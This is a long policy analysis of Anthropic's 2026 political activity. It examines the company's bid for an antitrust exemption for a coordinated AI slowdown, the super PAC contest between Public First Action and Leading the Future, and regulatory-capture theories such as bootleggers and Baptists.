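Anthropic's request for relief from antitrust law is the hardest case, because the same agreement could be both a valuable safety measure and a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies promised one another to slow down, each could spend more time on safety without fear of losing customers to the others. They could also spend less on improving their products and charge more for them. Permission to limit competition is close to the favours that Stigler thought industries want most from the state.

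Anthropic had raised the subject long before it led the market. In 2023 it asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination existing law allows. In June 2026 its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, suggested a coordinated and verified slowdown, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before Amodei took up the idea in public, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

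Amodei made his request publicly in a mid-September essay, which said that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, as The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) recounted. Sam Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a larger request by AI companies, which approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

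"Narrow" is a fair description of a waiver that covers conversations about safety, but it fits less well the plan those conversations were meant to serve. The essay proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". A limit on how fast rivals may improve their products is about as serious a restraint as competitors can agree on. Amodei also wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was probably trying to reassure companies that fear falling behind, but to an antitrust lawyer it would sound like a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

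Officials criticized the request. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). On the same day, Senator Ted Cruz accused AI executives of wanting to "lock in our monopoly status", and Senator Josh Hawley said he would never consent (remarks reprinted in Investment Watch Blog, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the left, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

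On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the plan was legally risky. According to The Next Web, they rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. If the case gets far enough for them to demand internal documents, those could be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than any lobbying report.

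Legal scholars and practitioners disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and only began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Just Security argued that fear of antitrust suits had held back a joint response to distillation, and that official opinions often take months, which is too slow in an emergency. A Lawfare article suggested that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The lawyer Evan Miller, however, thought companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate implied (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The information-sharing on distillation among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supports his view, at least for exchanges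 that don't limit anyone's products.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but said guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected safety as a defence for suppressing competition. Courts could also reject that defence for an agreement to slow AI development, even if the companies were sincere, so Amodei has an honest reason to ask for a change in the law.

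The five premises give a mixed result here. Anthropic did seek the waiver. It would gain if a slowdown preserved its lead, though it would also give up the chance to pull further ahead. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, so it wasn't obviously aimed at them, but competitors also welcome a cartel that includes them. Customers and any company left out of the agreement would lose. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which the largest developers already share information, has no start-up members. Whether the public would lose overall depends on how dangerous the race is and on whether the companies used the extra time for safety.

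Anthropic could make its case more convincing without any new law. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned collaboration, by requesting a business review letter. A request to share test results and incident reports would raise few objections. If the companies asked about an agreement on the speed of development, they would have to explain who could join, who would check compliance and when the agreement would end. Officials hostile to the idea could then examine those answers before anyone slowed down.

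## The counterweight defence, premise by premise

Defenders of the counterweight argument need only show that AI companies and investors were spending heavily against strict rules, and that policy would have been more lopsided if nobody had opposed them. The argument can succeed even if Anthropic had a stake in the outcome. The second claim compares what happened with an unobserved case in which Leading the Future had its millions and the Public First network did not exist.

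Opposing spending is a counterweight only if it leaves influence more balanced than it would otherwise have been. Suppose industry groups would spend $24 million against strict rules if unopposed, and their opponents spend $20 million, which cuts the gap to $4 million. If the industry groups respond by adding another $20 million, the gap returns to $24 million and the result is an arms race, with more money in politics and the same imbalance. If the opponents instead spend $60 million against the original $24 million, the gap becomes $36 million in the other direction, and policy may end up more lopsided than before. If the original $24 million would never have changed a vote, the opponents' spending is mere opposition, because there was no influence to offset.

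The defence rests on four premises:

1. The money against strict AI rules was larger than the money for them, and came first.
2. Left unanswered, it would have tilted policy.
3. The Public First network offset it.
4. The result is closer to what the public wants.

### Who had more money

The next table shows the position at the end of June 2026, a week after the Manhattan primary. Lobbying figures cover January to June, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

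| | Leading the Future network | Public First network and Anthropic | Other technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the groups' own account | Over $140 million (in April) | Over $80 million | – |
| Raised by super PACs, from federal filings | $75.8 million | About $22 million | – |
| Spent on candidates | $24 million | $20 million | – |
| Cash left in super PACs | $31.5 million, in the lead committee alone | $2.1 million | – |
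| Federal lobbying | – | $3.5 million | About $27 million |

The candidate spending figures come from CNBC, and the $75.8 million from Citation Needed's tracker. The tracker listed only $9.2 million raised by Public First's super PACs, which can't be complete because it also listed $20.8 million in spending by them. Adding the cash that Axios found in their accounts to CNBC's $20 million gives about $22 million.

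The groups' own totals are larger because they cover more organisations. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that an earlier claim of $125 million for Leading the Future included affiliated super PACs and nonprofit advocacy groups. Public First Action's $80 million also includes a nonprofit's income.

The lobbying figure for other companies combines spending by Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The totals for the last three come from digi.no. Meta spent $13.1 million, and another $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold. Because these sums cover lobbying on every subject, the companies spent less than $27 million opposing strict AI rules, perhaps much less.

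On candidates, then, the two networks had spent similar sums, though Leading the Future had raised more and had far more left. The balance changes again with the choice of groups:

| What is counted | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate spending by all groups on each side, late June | $22 million | $28 million | 0.8 to 1 |
| Candidate spending by the two networks, end of June | $24 million | $20 million | 1.2 to 1 |
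| Candidate spending by the two networks, just before the Manhattan primary | $23.5 million | $16.6 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| Money the two networks said they had raised | $140 million | $80 million | 1.8 to 1 |
| The same, plus Meta's planned spending on its own super PACs | $205 million | $80 million | 2.6 to 1 |
| The same, plus Innovation Council Action's pledge | $305 million | $80 million | 3.8 to 1 |

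The first row is a Transformer count that Rogelberg cited. The safety side is probably ahead in that count because it includes groups such as You Can Push Back, which spent heavily on Alex Bores. The third row is an OpenSecrets count reported by Michigan Public. The last two rows mix money in hand with pledged money. Meta aimed its $65 million mainly at state races, and The Nation described Innovation Council Action's $100 million as a pledge.

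Industry money also went to groups with wider aims. In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a report for the watchdog Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) traced $60 million from technology and AI companies to federal super PACs by the end of March. Leading the Future received $50.1 million of it and the pro-Trump MAGA Inc. received $6 million, on top of the Brockmans' personal gift. But a gift to the president's super PAC supports everything he does, so counting all of it as spending on AI rules would be misleading.

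The claim that industry had more money is right about fundraising but doubtful about candidate spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) put the total raised by all AI-focused PACs at $107 million in mid-August, and Leading the Future's network accounted for about 70% of that. But the network had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October, close to the $26.4 million that Public First's super PACs had spent by December. The fundraising gap matters mostly as a threat, because unspent money can worry a legislator who expects it to be used in the next election, while election results depend more on the spending gap.

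### Who started it

If the contest began with super PACs, industry moved first, since Leading the Future launched in August 2025, three months before Public First Action's founders set up their group. Sledge reported that the founders' network aimed to counter Leading the Future's influence.

Adam Kovacevich, the trade group leader and former Google executive, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's growing involvement in legislation. In 2024 Anthropic gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed, and it later endorsed other state bills. Without Anthropic's push for such laws, Kovacevich said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily".

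If he is right, Anthropic helped to provoke the spending that its allies later had to offset. But Anthropic was then supporting bills, not paying for campaigns, and its lobbying budget for all of 2024 was no more than about $1.3 million. Companies and investors could have responded with their own arguments and lobbyists, but they chose a super PAC modelled on Fairshake, which Andreessen Horowitz had already helped to fund. The firm might well have tried the same method on AI whatever Anthropic did.

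The fundraising that followed shows little sign of an arms race. Leading the Future's main donors gave two-thirds of their money in 2025, when Public First's super PACs had barely any. They had probably promised the rest at the launch. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September.

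Its opponents kept raising money, so only their side escalated. The Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations in October, and Tomorrow Together, another new safety group, announced $4 million in spending.

The Manhattan primary was an exception. In the last few weeks, spending against Bores roughly doubled, and spending for him may have more than tripled. Some of the increase was probably a direct response to the other side's spending, since each side could see the other's large purchases within a day or two.

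### Whether unanswered money would have tilted policy

The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws before either super PAC network existed. That year, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent about 16 times as much on lobbying as Anthropic, though not all of that money went to fighting state laws.

That result is less surprising in light of the largest study of the subject. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington for four years and found that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. The issues were chosen at random, so the study was not limited to famous fights. Beth Leech, who co-wrote the book, and Pfaff later summarised it as finding that, in most cases, the groups with the most money were not the most likely to win.

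A paper from the same project, *Does Money Buy Power?*, drew on more than 300 interviews and on records of over 1,200 organisations. Businesses and other occupational groups had a clear advantage in resources. But according to a review of the book published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, those resources had little relation to policy outcomes, both for single groups and for whole coalitions.

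Much of the explanation is that existing policy is hard to change. Baumgartner and colleagues described a "tremendous bias in favor of the status quo", though they also found that when a campaign succeeds, policy tends to change a lot. In the fight over AI, that bias helps Public First on preemption, because states may now regulate AI and Leading the Future has to change the law, while Public First only has to prevent a change. But Public First has the harder task on safety duties for developers, since no federal law sets them.

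The counterweight defence is therefore weakest on preemption, where its supporters rely on it most. Opponents of preemption benefited from legislative inertia and had already won once without a super PAC. Money matters more for passing safety rules, because supporters must get a bill through both chambers and past a president who dislikes the idea. But passing those rules means changing policy, so "counterweight" describes only part of what Anthropic's allies are doing.

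The research can't show that unopposed money is harmless. If well-funded groups usually face well-funded opponents, their budgets will predict little about who wins, even though each side would do worse if it stopped spending. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories by rich groups, which a study of later changes would miss. The book came out a year before *Citizens United*, so it doesn't cover super PACs or the threats they can make.

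The AI industry may also have had more success outside Congress. Campaign Legal Center traced the industry's heavy political spending to late 2024, when companies gave to Trump's inauguration, and argued that these donations clearly gave them influence over policy. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws came days after Congress refused for the second time to override those laws. The timing fits the group's argument, but Trump also had other reasons, including competition with China. If the donations helped produce the order, Public First's spending on congressional races did nothing to offset them.

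### How one side's influence can offset the other's

Political scientists long wondered why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) proposed an answer in *Counteractive Lobbying*. In their model, legislators are unsure what a policy would do, and each group gives them information that favours its own side. A group gains little by lobbying an ally who would vote its way anyway. It lobbies that ally when opponents are doing so too and might otherwise change the ally's mind.

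They tested the idea on the 1987 fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Groups tended to lobby friendly senators when the other side had lobbied them, as the theory predicted. In *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996), they defended the argument against criticism from Baumgartner and Leech.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered a rival explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), arguing that lobbying works like a grant to an ally who lacks time and staff. The lobbyist supplies research, drafts and political advice, so the legislator can do more of what he or she already wanted to do. In this account, groups on opposite sides don't cancel each other out, because each helps its own allies work harder. Opposing money could therefore produce more bills on both sides without stopping any of them.

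Both theories concern lobbying, but they suggest different patterns of campaign spending. A group that wants to counteract its opponent should spend where the opponent spends, while one that wants to subsidise its champions should support them whether or not anyone is attacking them.

Public First both countered Leading the Future's spending and backed politicians it liked. About $14 million of its super PACs' $26.4 million went to the Manhattan primary and Illinois's 2nd District, where Leading the Future was spending on the other side. In Manhattan, Bores was both a champion of AI rules and a target, so that race fits either explanation. Most of the rest supported politicians whom Leading the Future was not attacking, such as Senator Pete Ricketts.

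The offset looks smaller as a share of Leading the Future's spending. The same two races account for only about $9 million of the $28.4 million its network had spent by mid-October, and including a few smaller clashes would not change that share much. Public First left most of its rival's advertising unanswered in the races where those ads ran. Other groups answered some of it, including the Guardrails Alliance, which had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

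In Manhattan, the safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. The resulting $11 million gap in his favour was larger than the $8 million gap he would have faced without the safety groups' money, so on AI money alone they overcorrected. But Michael Bloomberg also gave $10 million to help Bores's main rival, for reasons unrelated to AI. Counting that, the two sides were close to even: Bores's supporters had about $19 million and his opponents about $18 million.

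Public First Action also hopes to influence politicians whose races it never enters. Brad Carson, its co-founder, promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", as Axios reported. A legislator who would otherwise drop a bill for fear of $8 million in attack ads may keep it if someone will pay for a defence. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If the same is true of AI super PACs, a believable promise could reduce that leverage without an ad running.

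Public First's finances made Carson's promise hard to believe. Its super PACs had $2.1 million in cash when he made it, and they had already spent about $13 million on Bores, who lost. Defending ten more candidates on that scale would have cost $130 million, more than Public First Action says it has ever raised. Leading the Future, with $31.5 million in its main account, couldn't afford ten such attacks either, so a legislator's risk of facing one was low. But a politician deciding whether to sponsor a bill may think more about what happened to Bores than about the odds.

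Anthropic's money is a further step away from any of this because of the condition on its $40 million. Unless the gifts freed other donors' money for election campaigns, they could only offset other issue advocacy, such as the $10 million campaign for preemption that Leading the Future and its nonprofit ran in 2025. Public First Action has a comparable $15 million effort to win over conservatives, so the two sides' announced budgets are similar, at least for issue advertising.

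### What lawmakers and donors did

Few lawmakers have said that either side's money changed what they did. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin. But he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act before either network spent anything in his race, and he didn't owe his victory to either one. After the primary, Axios saw no sign that future candidates would be reluctant to support AI safety.

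In at least one case the super PAC seems to have adapted to the politician. Leading the Future's network spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. This suggests the network was not trying to punish everyone who backed strict rules.

Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them. The number of bills supports him, since POGO cited a count of at least 99 in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. But public alarm about AI was also rising, so the count doesn't show that Public First produced the bills.

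The lack of testimony from lawmakers is weak evidence against intimidation, since those who give in usually keep quiet. But a legislator who found the courage to sponsor a bill because Public First offered support could say so with much less embarrassment, so the lack of such accounts is slightly stronger evidence that its support hasn't had this effect.

Donors changed their behaviour more visibly. Greg Brockman decided not to give a second $25 million, which was nearly as much as Public First's super PACs spent on elections in the whole cycle. Ron Conway, another early backer of Leading the Future, regretted his donation, according to Jay Carney, who works for him. The group still finished the campaign with over $20 million unspent, though these losses may limit what it can do in 2028. However, the pressure on Brockman came largely from his own staff, who did not need a super PAC to apply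 it.

### What the public wants

Polls show broad unease about AI and support for more regulation, but they say much less about which rules people want.

| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| Poll cited by Anthropic, February 2026 | 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI |
| NBC, March 2026 | 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits |
| Blue Rose Research, reported in June 2026 | AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues |
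| Gallup, reported in September 2026 | 70% opposed AI data centres in their area |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress |

The Gallup figure comes from Campaign Legal Center, which said opponents mainly cited the environment and quality of life. Anthropic chose the 69% poll to support its announcement, but the other results are consistent with it. The 69% poll was taken before Public First's super PACs had spent much, so their advertising can't have created the demand for regulation.

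On whether there should be more or fewer rules, Public First is closer to public opinion than a group that wants to limit regulation. But none of these polls covered whether Congress should override state laws, whether outside evaluators should test models, or whether an agency should be able to block a release. Someone who wants "more regulation" might be content with the light national framework that Leading the Future supports, or might want much stricter rules than Anthropic does.

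AI's low ranking in June supports the counterweight argument. When voters aren't watching an issue closely, a legislator can please a donor at little risk, so organised money has more influence and spending against it is more useful. As attention grows, spending on either side should matter less. Hashim wrote in October that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation and that no amount of super PAC money could overcome that. If he is right, public opinion was reducing Leading the Future's influence, and Public First deserves only part of the credit for that.

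No one can yet show that policy has moved closer to what the public wants, either. Congress has passed neither preemption nor a safety law. Leaving the states free to act is probably closer to majority opinion than overriding them with nothing in return, but Congress might have left them free through inertia even without Public First.

### A contest between companies

Many campaign finance reformers reject the idea that one AI company can balance others. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz in a small set of "Big AI" donors, and argues that when an industry's main players dominate the debate over its own regulation, they drown out everyone else. Claypool, writing for Public Citizen, makes a similar argument. He mentions Anthropic's first gift alongside Meta's $65 million as corporate money missing from the federal totals, although the two companies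 wanted different laws.

Issue One includes Anthropic in its counts of technology lobbying. Alix Fraser, a vice president there, accused technology companies in April of using their money to "overpower voters". Michael Beckel, also of Issue One, told Michigan Public that such spending helps decide who takes part when Congress writes a law, and what views they bring. Molly White told the same outlet that the fight between the networks mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

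Public First Action answers that it speaks for a majority. Carson said in June that voters were "firmly pro-safeguards" and that ignoring them was now the political risk. His co-founder, Chris Stewart, said both parties want to protect children and defend workers. This is a somewhat convincing reply to the charge that the group works only for Anthropic, because it also has donors at rival companies and campaigns on subjects that Anthropic's framework leaves out.

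But two companies can disagree about one set of rules and still leave out much of what voters care about. The clearest example is data centres, which most people oppose having nearby. Anthropic needs many of them and lobbies on permits to build and power them. Public First Action's stated priorities don't include limiting them, and Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future had added a super PAC, Building the Future, to support data centres. In Illinois, both networks opposed the same progressives, and voters who agreed with those progressives had no AI super PAC on their side.

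Research on lobbying suggests this is a common problem. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that the lobbying community reflects elite interests so strongly that it won't alter the balance of power unless its membership changes. According to the Cato Institute's review, money doesn't guarantee victory but does secure a chance to compete, and the concerns of the poor rarely reach the congressional agenda. By that account, Anthropic's money could make the argument between AI companies more even without improving the public's representation in it.

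The objection defeats a claim to speak for the public, but a counterweight only has to make policy less lopsided. The reformers' remedies would treat Public First and Leading the Future alike. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure, stricter limits on coordination and an end to unlimited election spending. Claypool supports the DISCLOSE Act, the Abolish Super PACs Act and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. Congress has passed none of these measures, so if Public First had closed in January, Leading the Future would have faced less opposition in 2026 and ordinary voters would have gained no new voice.

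Voters did have other ways to resist the industry, such as November's ballot measures on data centres. A town can vote on a data centre because it knows where the building will go, but Congress and a few state legislatures, not towns, will decide how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its next model. The companies will supply much of the technical advice for those decisions, and the public will depend far more on organised groups and their funders than it does in a local vote.

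## When private interest and public aim point the same way

Anthropic's spending could be both an attempt at capture, which depends on whom a rule benefits, and a counterweight, which depends on whether one side's money offsets the other's. Suppose Public First Action helps stop Congress from overriding state AI laws without offering anything in return, and a later safety law contains a broad ban on distillation that protects every company with a strong model. Anthropic's defenders would then be right about the fight over state laws, and its critics about the distillation ban.

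### Bootleggers and Baptists

A standard economic account of such alliances comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976, Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. Many of the regulators he had expected to teach economics already knew it. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared his office would get rid of those rules.

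Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public, and officials liked a simple, easily enforced rule. The two groups didn't need to meet or deceive each other, since each had its own reasons for wanting the law. He thought such alliances did best when they addressed a broad public concern. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he noted that scholars had since used the idea to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

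Marc Andreessen, whose firm later became Leading the Future's largest donor, applied the idea to AI in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he described the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source models. A month later, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel".

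Andreessen also argued that anyone who earns a salary or grants for warning about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". That stretches the term, because a researcher's salary may bias her, but she doesn't gain when a rule keeps a competitor out of the market. The same test would also disqualify everyone whom Andreessen Horowitz pays to argue against regulation. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a related charge about organisations that warn of AI's harms. Money from Anthropic's allies is a reason to ask what those allies stand to gain, but an ally can share the company's concerns about AI without profiting from its success.

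Andreessen accepted that exposing people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. The "Baptists," who sincerely believe AI needs regulation, could be right about AI even if every "bootlegger" who stood to profit from regulation agreed with them.

### Who plays each part

Public First Action looks like the Baptists, who support a rule on principle, while Anthropic looks like both the Baptists and the bootleggers, who profit from it. Anthropic's leaders have warned about AI's dangers since before it had a lead to protect, and it could profit from some of the rules it wants. But Anthropic would have to obey the safety rules it asks for, whereas Sunday closing doesn't restrict a bootlegger, who already works outside the law. A closer comparison is the owner of a large bar who asks the city to require an expensive licence because he can afford one.

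The model is most useful where the two groups want different versions of a rule, because Baptists care whether it prevents harm and bootleggers care who bears the cost. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 showed such a difference. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the judge would have had to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. As Hashim reported, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the text did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Evaluators would have needed no licence and could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

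Andreessen had predicted that the bootleggers would win and the Baptists would be left wondering what went wrong. He pointed out that the biggest banks grew even bigger after the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But in October 2026 the Baptists objected to Anthropic's leaked bill within days, before any member of Congress had introduced it. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company known for promoting safety found itself on the defensive.

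Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a "meaningful standard" of proof for blocking a model as a guard against abuse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic seemed to him to be putting its business interests first.

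Another possible explanation is that Anthropic feared officials would act arbitrarily. The Commerce Department had forced its models offline in June, which gave the company a reason to want a judge to review the government's orders. That is still a private interest, though a different one from crushing competitors.

### Jobs, start-ups and China

Leading the Future's campaign also fits the model. Yandle wrote about industries that want regulation, but he also noted that every rule helps some people and burdens others, so removing one also benefits someone. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), Susan Dudley applied his theory to a period of deregulation and found that the moral arguments that succeed can vary greatly between administrations. Under Trump, competition with China has been one of the most effective of these arguments.

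Andreessen Horowitz made several such arguments in September 2025, the month after Leading the Future launched. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay on the firm's website, McCune (2025) described groups that campaign for AI safety as a "classic 'baptists and bootleggers' dynamic". He wrote that small businesses supply 46.4% of private-sector jobs, that heavy compliance costs protect incumbents, and that America risked handing the future to China. He also said the firm had built its political programme so that new companies could compete.

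Many people sincerely hold these public aims, which also benefit a firm that owns shares in AI companies. The argument about small businesses is the weakest, because hardly any of them train advanced models and the final RAISE Act exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against earlier proposals that had no such exemption.

China is a harder case, because both networks cite competition with it to argue for their policies. Public First Action's ads for Senator Pete Ricketts promoted his support for chip export controls, according to The Spokesman-Review. Leading the Future argues that the same competition calls for lighter rules on American developers. Someone worried mainly about China could want both policies. But Leading the Future has taken no clear public position on export controls, which suggests that China matters to it chiefly as an argument against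 rules at home.

The model fits Leading the Future less well in one respect. Yandle's Baptists were a separate movement with its own members, but Leading the Future got nearly all its money from two sources, so it looks more like bootleggers making the moral case themselves. Public First Action poses a different problem for the model, since it seems to have a broader set of donors but keeps most of their names secret.

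### The contest as commercial rivalry

On a third reading, each company's backers use politics to hold back the other company, and the choice of rules is secondary. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, suggested this in an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, saying the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) had treated Anthropic's first gift in much the same way the day after it was announced.

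Some of the evidence is good. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, staff and investors, and in June both were planning to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's president paid for one super PAC network, and the company's head of global affairs advised on setting it up. Constantin noted that OpenAI and Google also signed the open letter on open-weight models that Anthropic declined to sign.

But White also mentioned the companies' different approaches to safety, which are hard to separate from their rivalry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, so the policy dispute helped create the rivalry that supposedly explains it.

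Other facts don't fit. Leading the Future's largest donor is Andreessen Horowitz, not anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both support Illinois's SB 315, and both have worked with Google to detect distillation. Rogelberg judged that a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic, but OpenAI has to obey the same laws, so it is unclear how a patchwork would win Anthropic customers. Meta and Google paid for their own campaigns in state races, and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, who works for neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, spent millions supporting Alex Bores.

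Donations from employees fit this reading least well. Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Google, as well as Anthropic, gave to Public First PAC. An OpenAI shareholder who only wanted to beat Anthropic would not do that. The donations were small beside the Brockmans' $25 million, so they don't rule out rivalry as a motive for the largest donors. But they do show that people inside OpenAI disagree about the rules, as the two companies do.

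### What each reading predicts

The three readings are easier to test if each describes what Anthropic is trying to do. The table shows what to expect from the company under each one.

| Conduct | If Anthropic wants capture | If it wants to be a counterweight | If it wants to beat OpenAI | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules sought | Duties it already meets, with weak powers over its own models | Rules it would support even without a stake, including ones that could stop its releases | Rules that cost OpenAI more than Anthropic | Yes |
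| Openness about the money | Announces gifts that look public-spirited | Announces gifts, so that politicians know they have support | Announces gifts to impress customers and staff | No |
| Response to opponents' spending | Keeps paying while the rule is worth the cost | Spends more when opponents do and less when they stop | Follows the spending of OpenAI and its leaders | Yes |
| Conduct after a favourable rule passes | Defends the rule and resists anything stricter | Cuts back if the threat fades, and accepts stricter rules | Moves to the next issue that divides the companies | Yes |

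The rules Anthropic has sought are mixed evidence of regulatory capture. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The October draft bill would have overridden the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic supports, in return for federal powers that the bill's critics considered too weak. The draft fits capture better than the June statement does. But Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found that it kept the $500 million revenue test, so it was not aimed at start-ups. Nothing in it singled out OpenAI either.

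Anthropic's openness about its gifts hardly helps identify its motive, because a company with any of these motives would want credit for giving. The secrecy of Public First Action's other donors doesn't help much either, since they may have many reasons to stay anonymous.

The timing of the gifts fits the counterweight reading fairly well. Anthropic announced the first less than two weeks after the deadline for Leading the Future to name its 2025 donors, and the second four days after Axios reported that the rival super PAC still had $31.5 million to spend. Leading the Future was raising little new money by then, but its reserve was reason enough to respond. Greg Brockman's decision not to give again became public only at the end of September. No further gift from Anthropic has come to light since. Both the counterweight and rivalry readings would predict this, but the election also ended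 five weeks later, so there was less reason to give.

California is an early test of what Anthropic does after a law it likes has passed. Anthropic supported SB 53, which the state adopted in 2025. It then endorsed SB 315, which adds outside audits, and proposed federal duties that go beyond both. A firm that wanted only to protect SB 53 would have done neither. But Anthropic's October draft took its definition of a catastrophe directly from California law, and Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" those thresholds. If Congress passes a law in 2027, Anthropic's response to the first attempt to tighten it will be much better evidence than anything it has done so far.

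### How much the gift should change anyone's mind

Many people treat the $40 million itself as evidence of Anthropic's motives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a way to check how much it is worth:

odds after the gift = odds before × (chance that a self-interested firm gives ÷ chance that a sincere firm gives)

All the numbers in the next table are illustrative. The odds compare a self-interested Anthropic with a sincere one.

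| Chance a self-interested firm gives $40 million | Chance a sincere firm gives it | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 20% | 40% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

If both kinds of firm were equally likely to give, the gift should not change a reader's opinion. If a self-interested firm were twice as likely to give, the gift should double the reader's odds that Anthropic is self-interested. A reader who began at 50% should move to 67%, and one who began at 25% should move to 40%, so two reasonable people can see the same gift and still disagree.

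The true likelihood ratio is probably close to one. Constantin described Anthropic as the most valuable start-up in the world, so it could easily afford $40 million whether it wanted to prevent a catastrophe or shape a market. A donation that strained its finances would reveal more about its motives, as would a choice that a sincere firm and a selfish one would make differently. For example, if a self-interested firm were three times as likely as a sincere one to circulate the October draft, a reader who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, in favor of self-interest.

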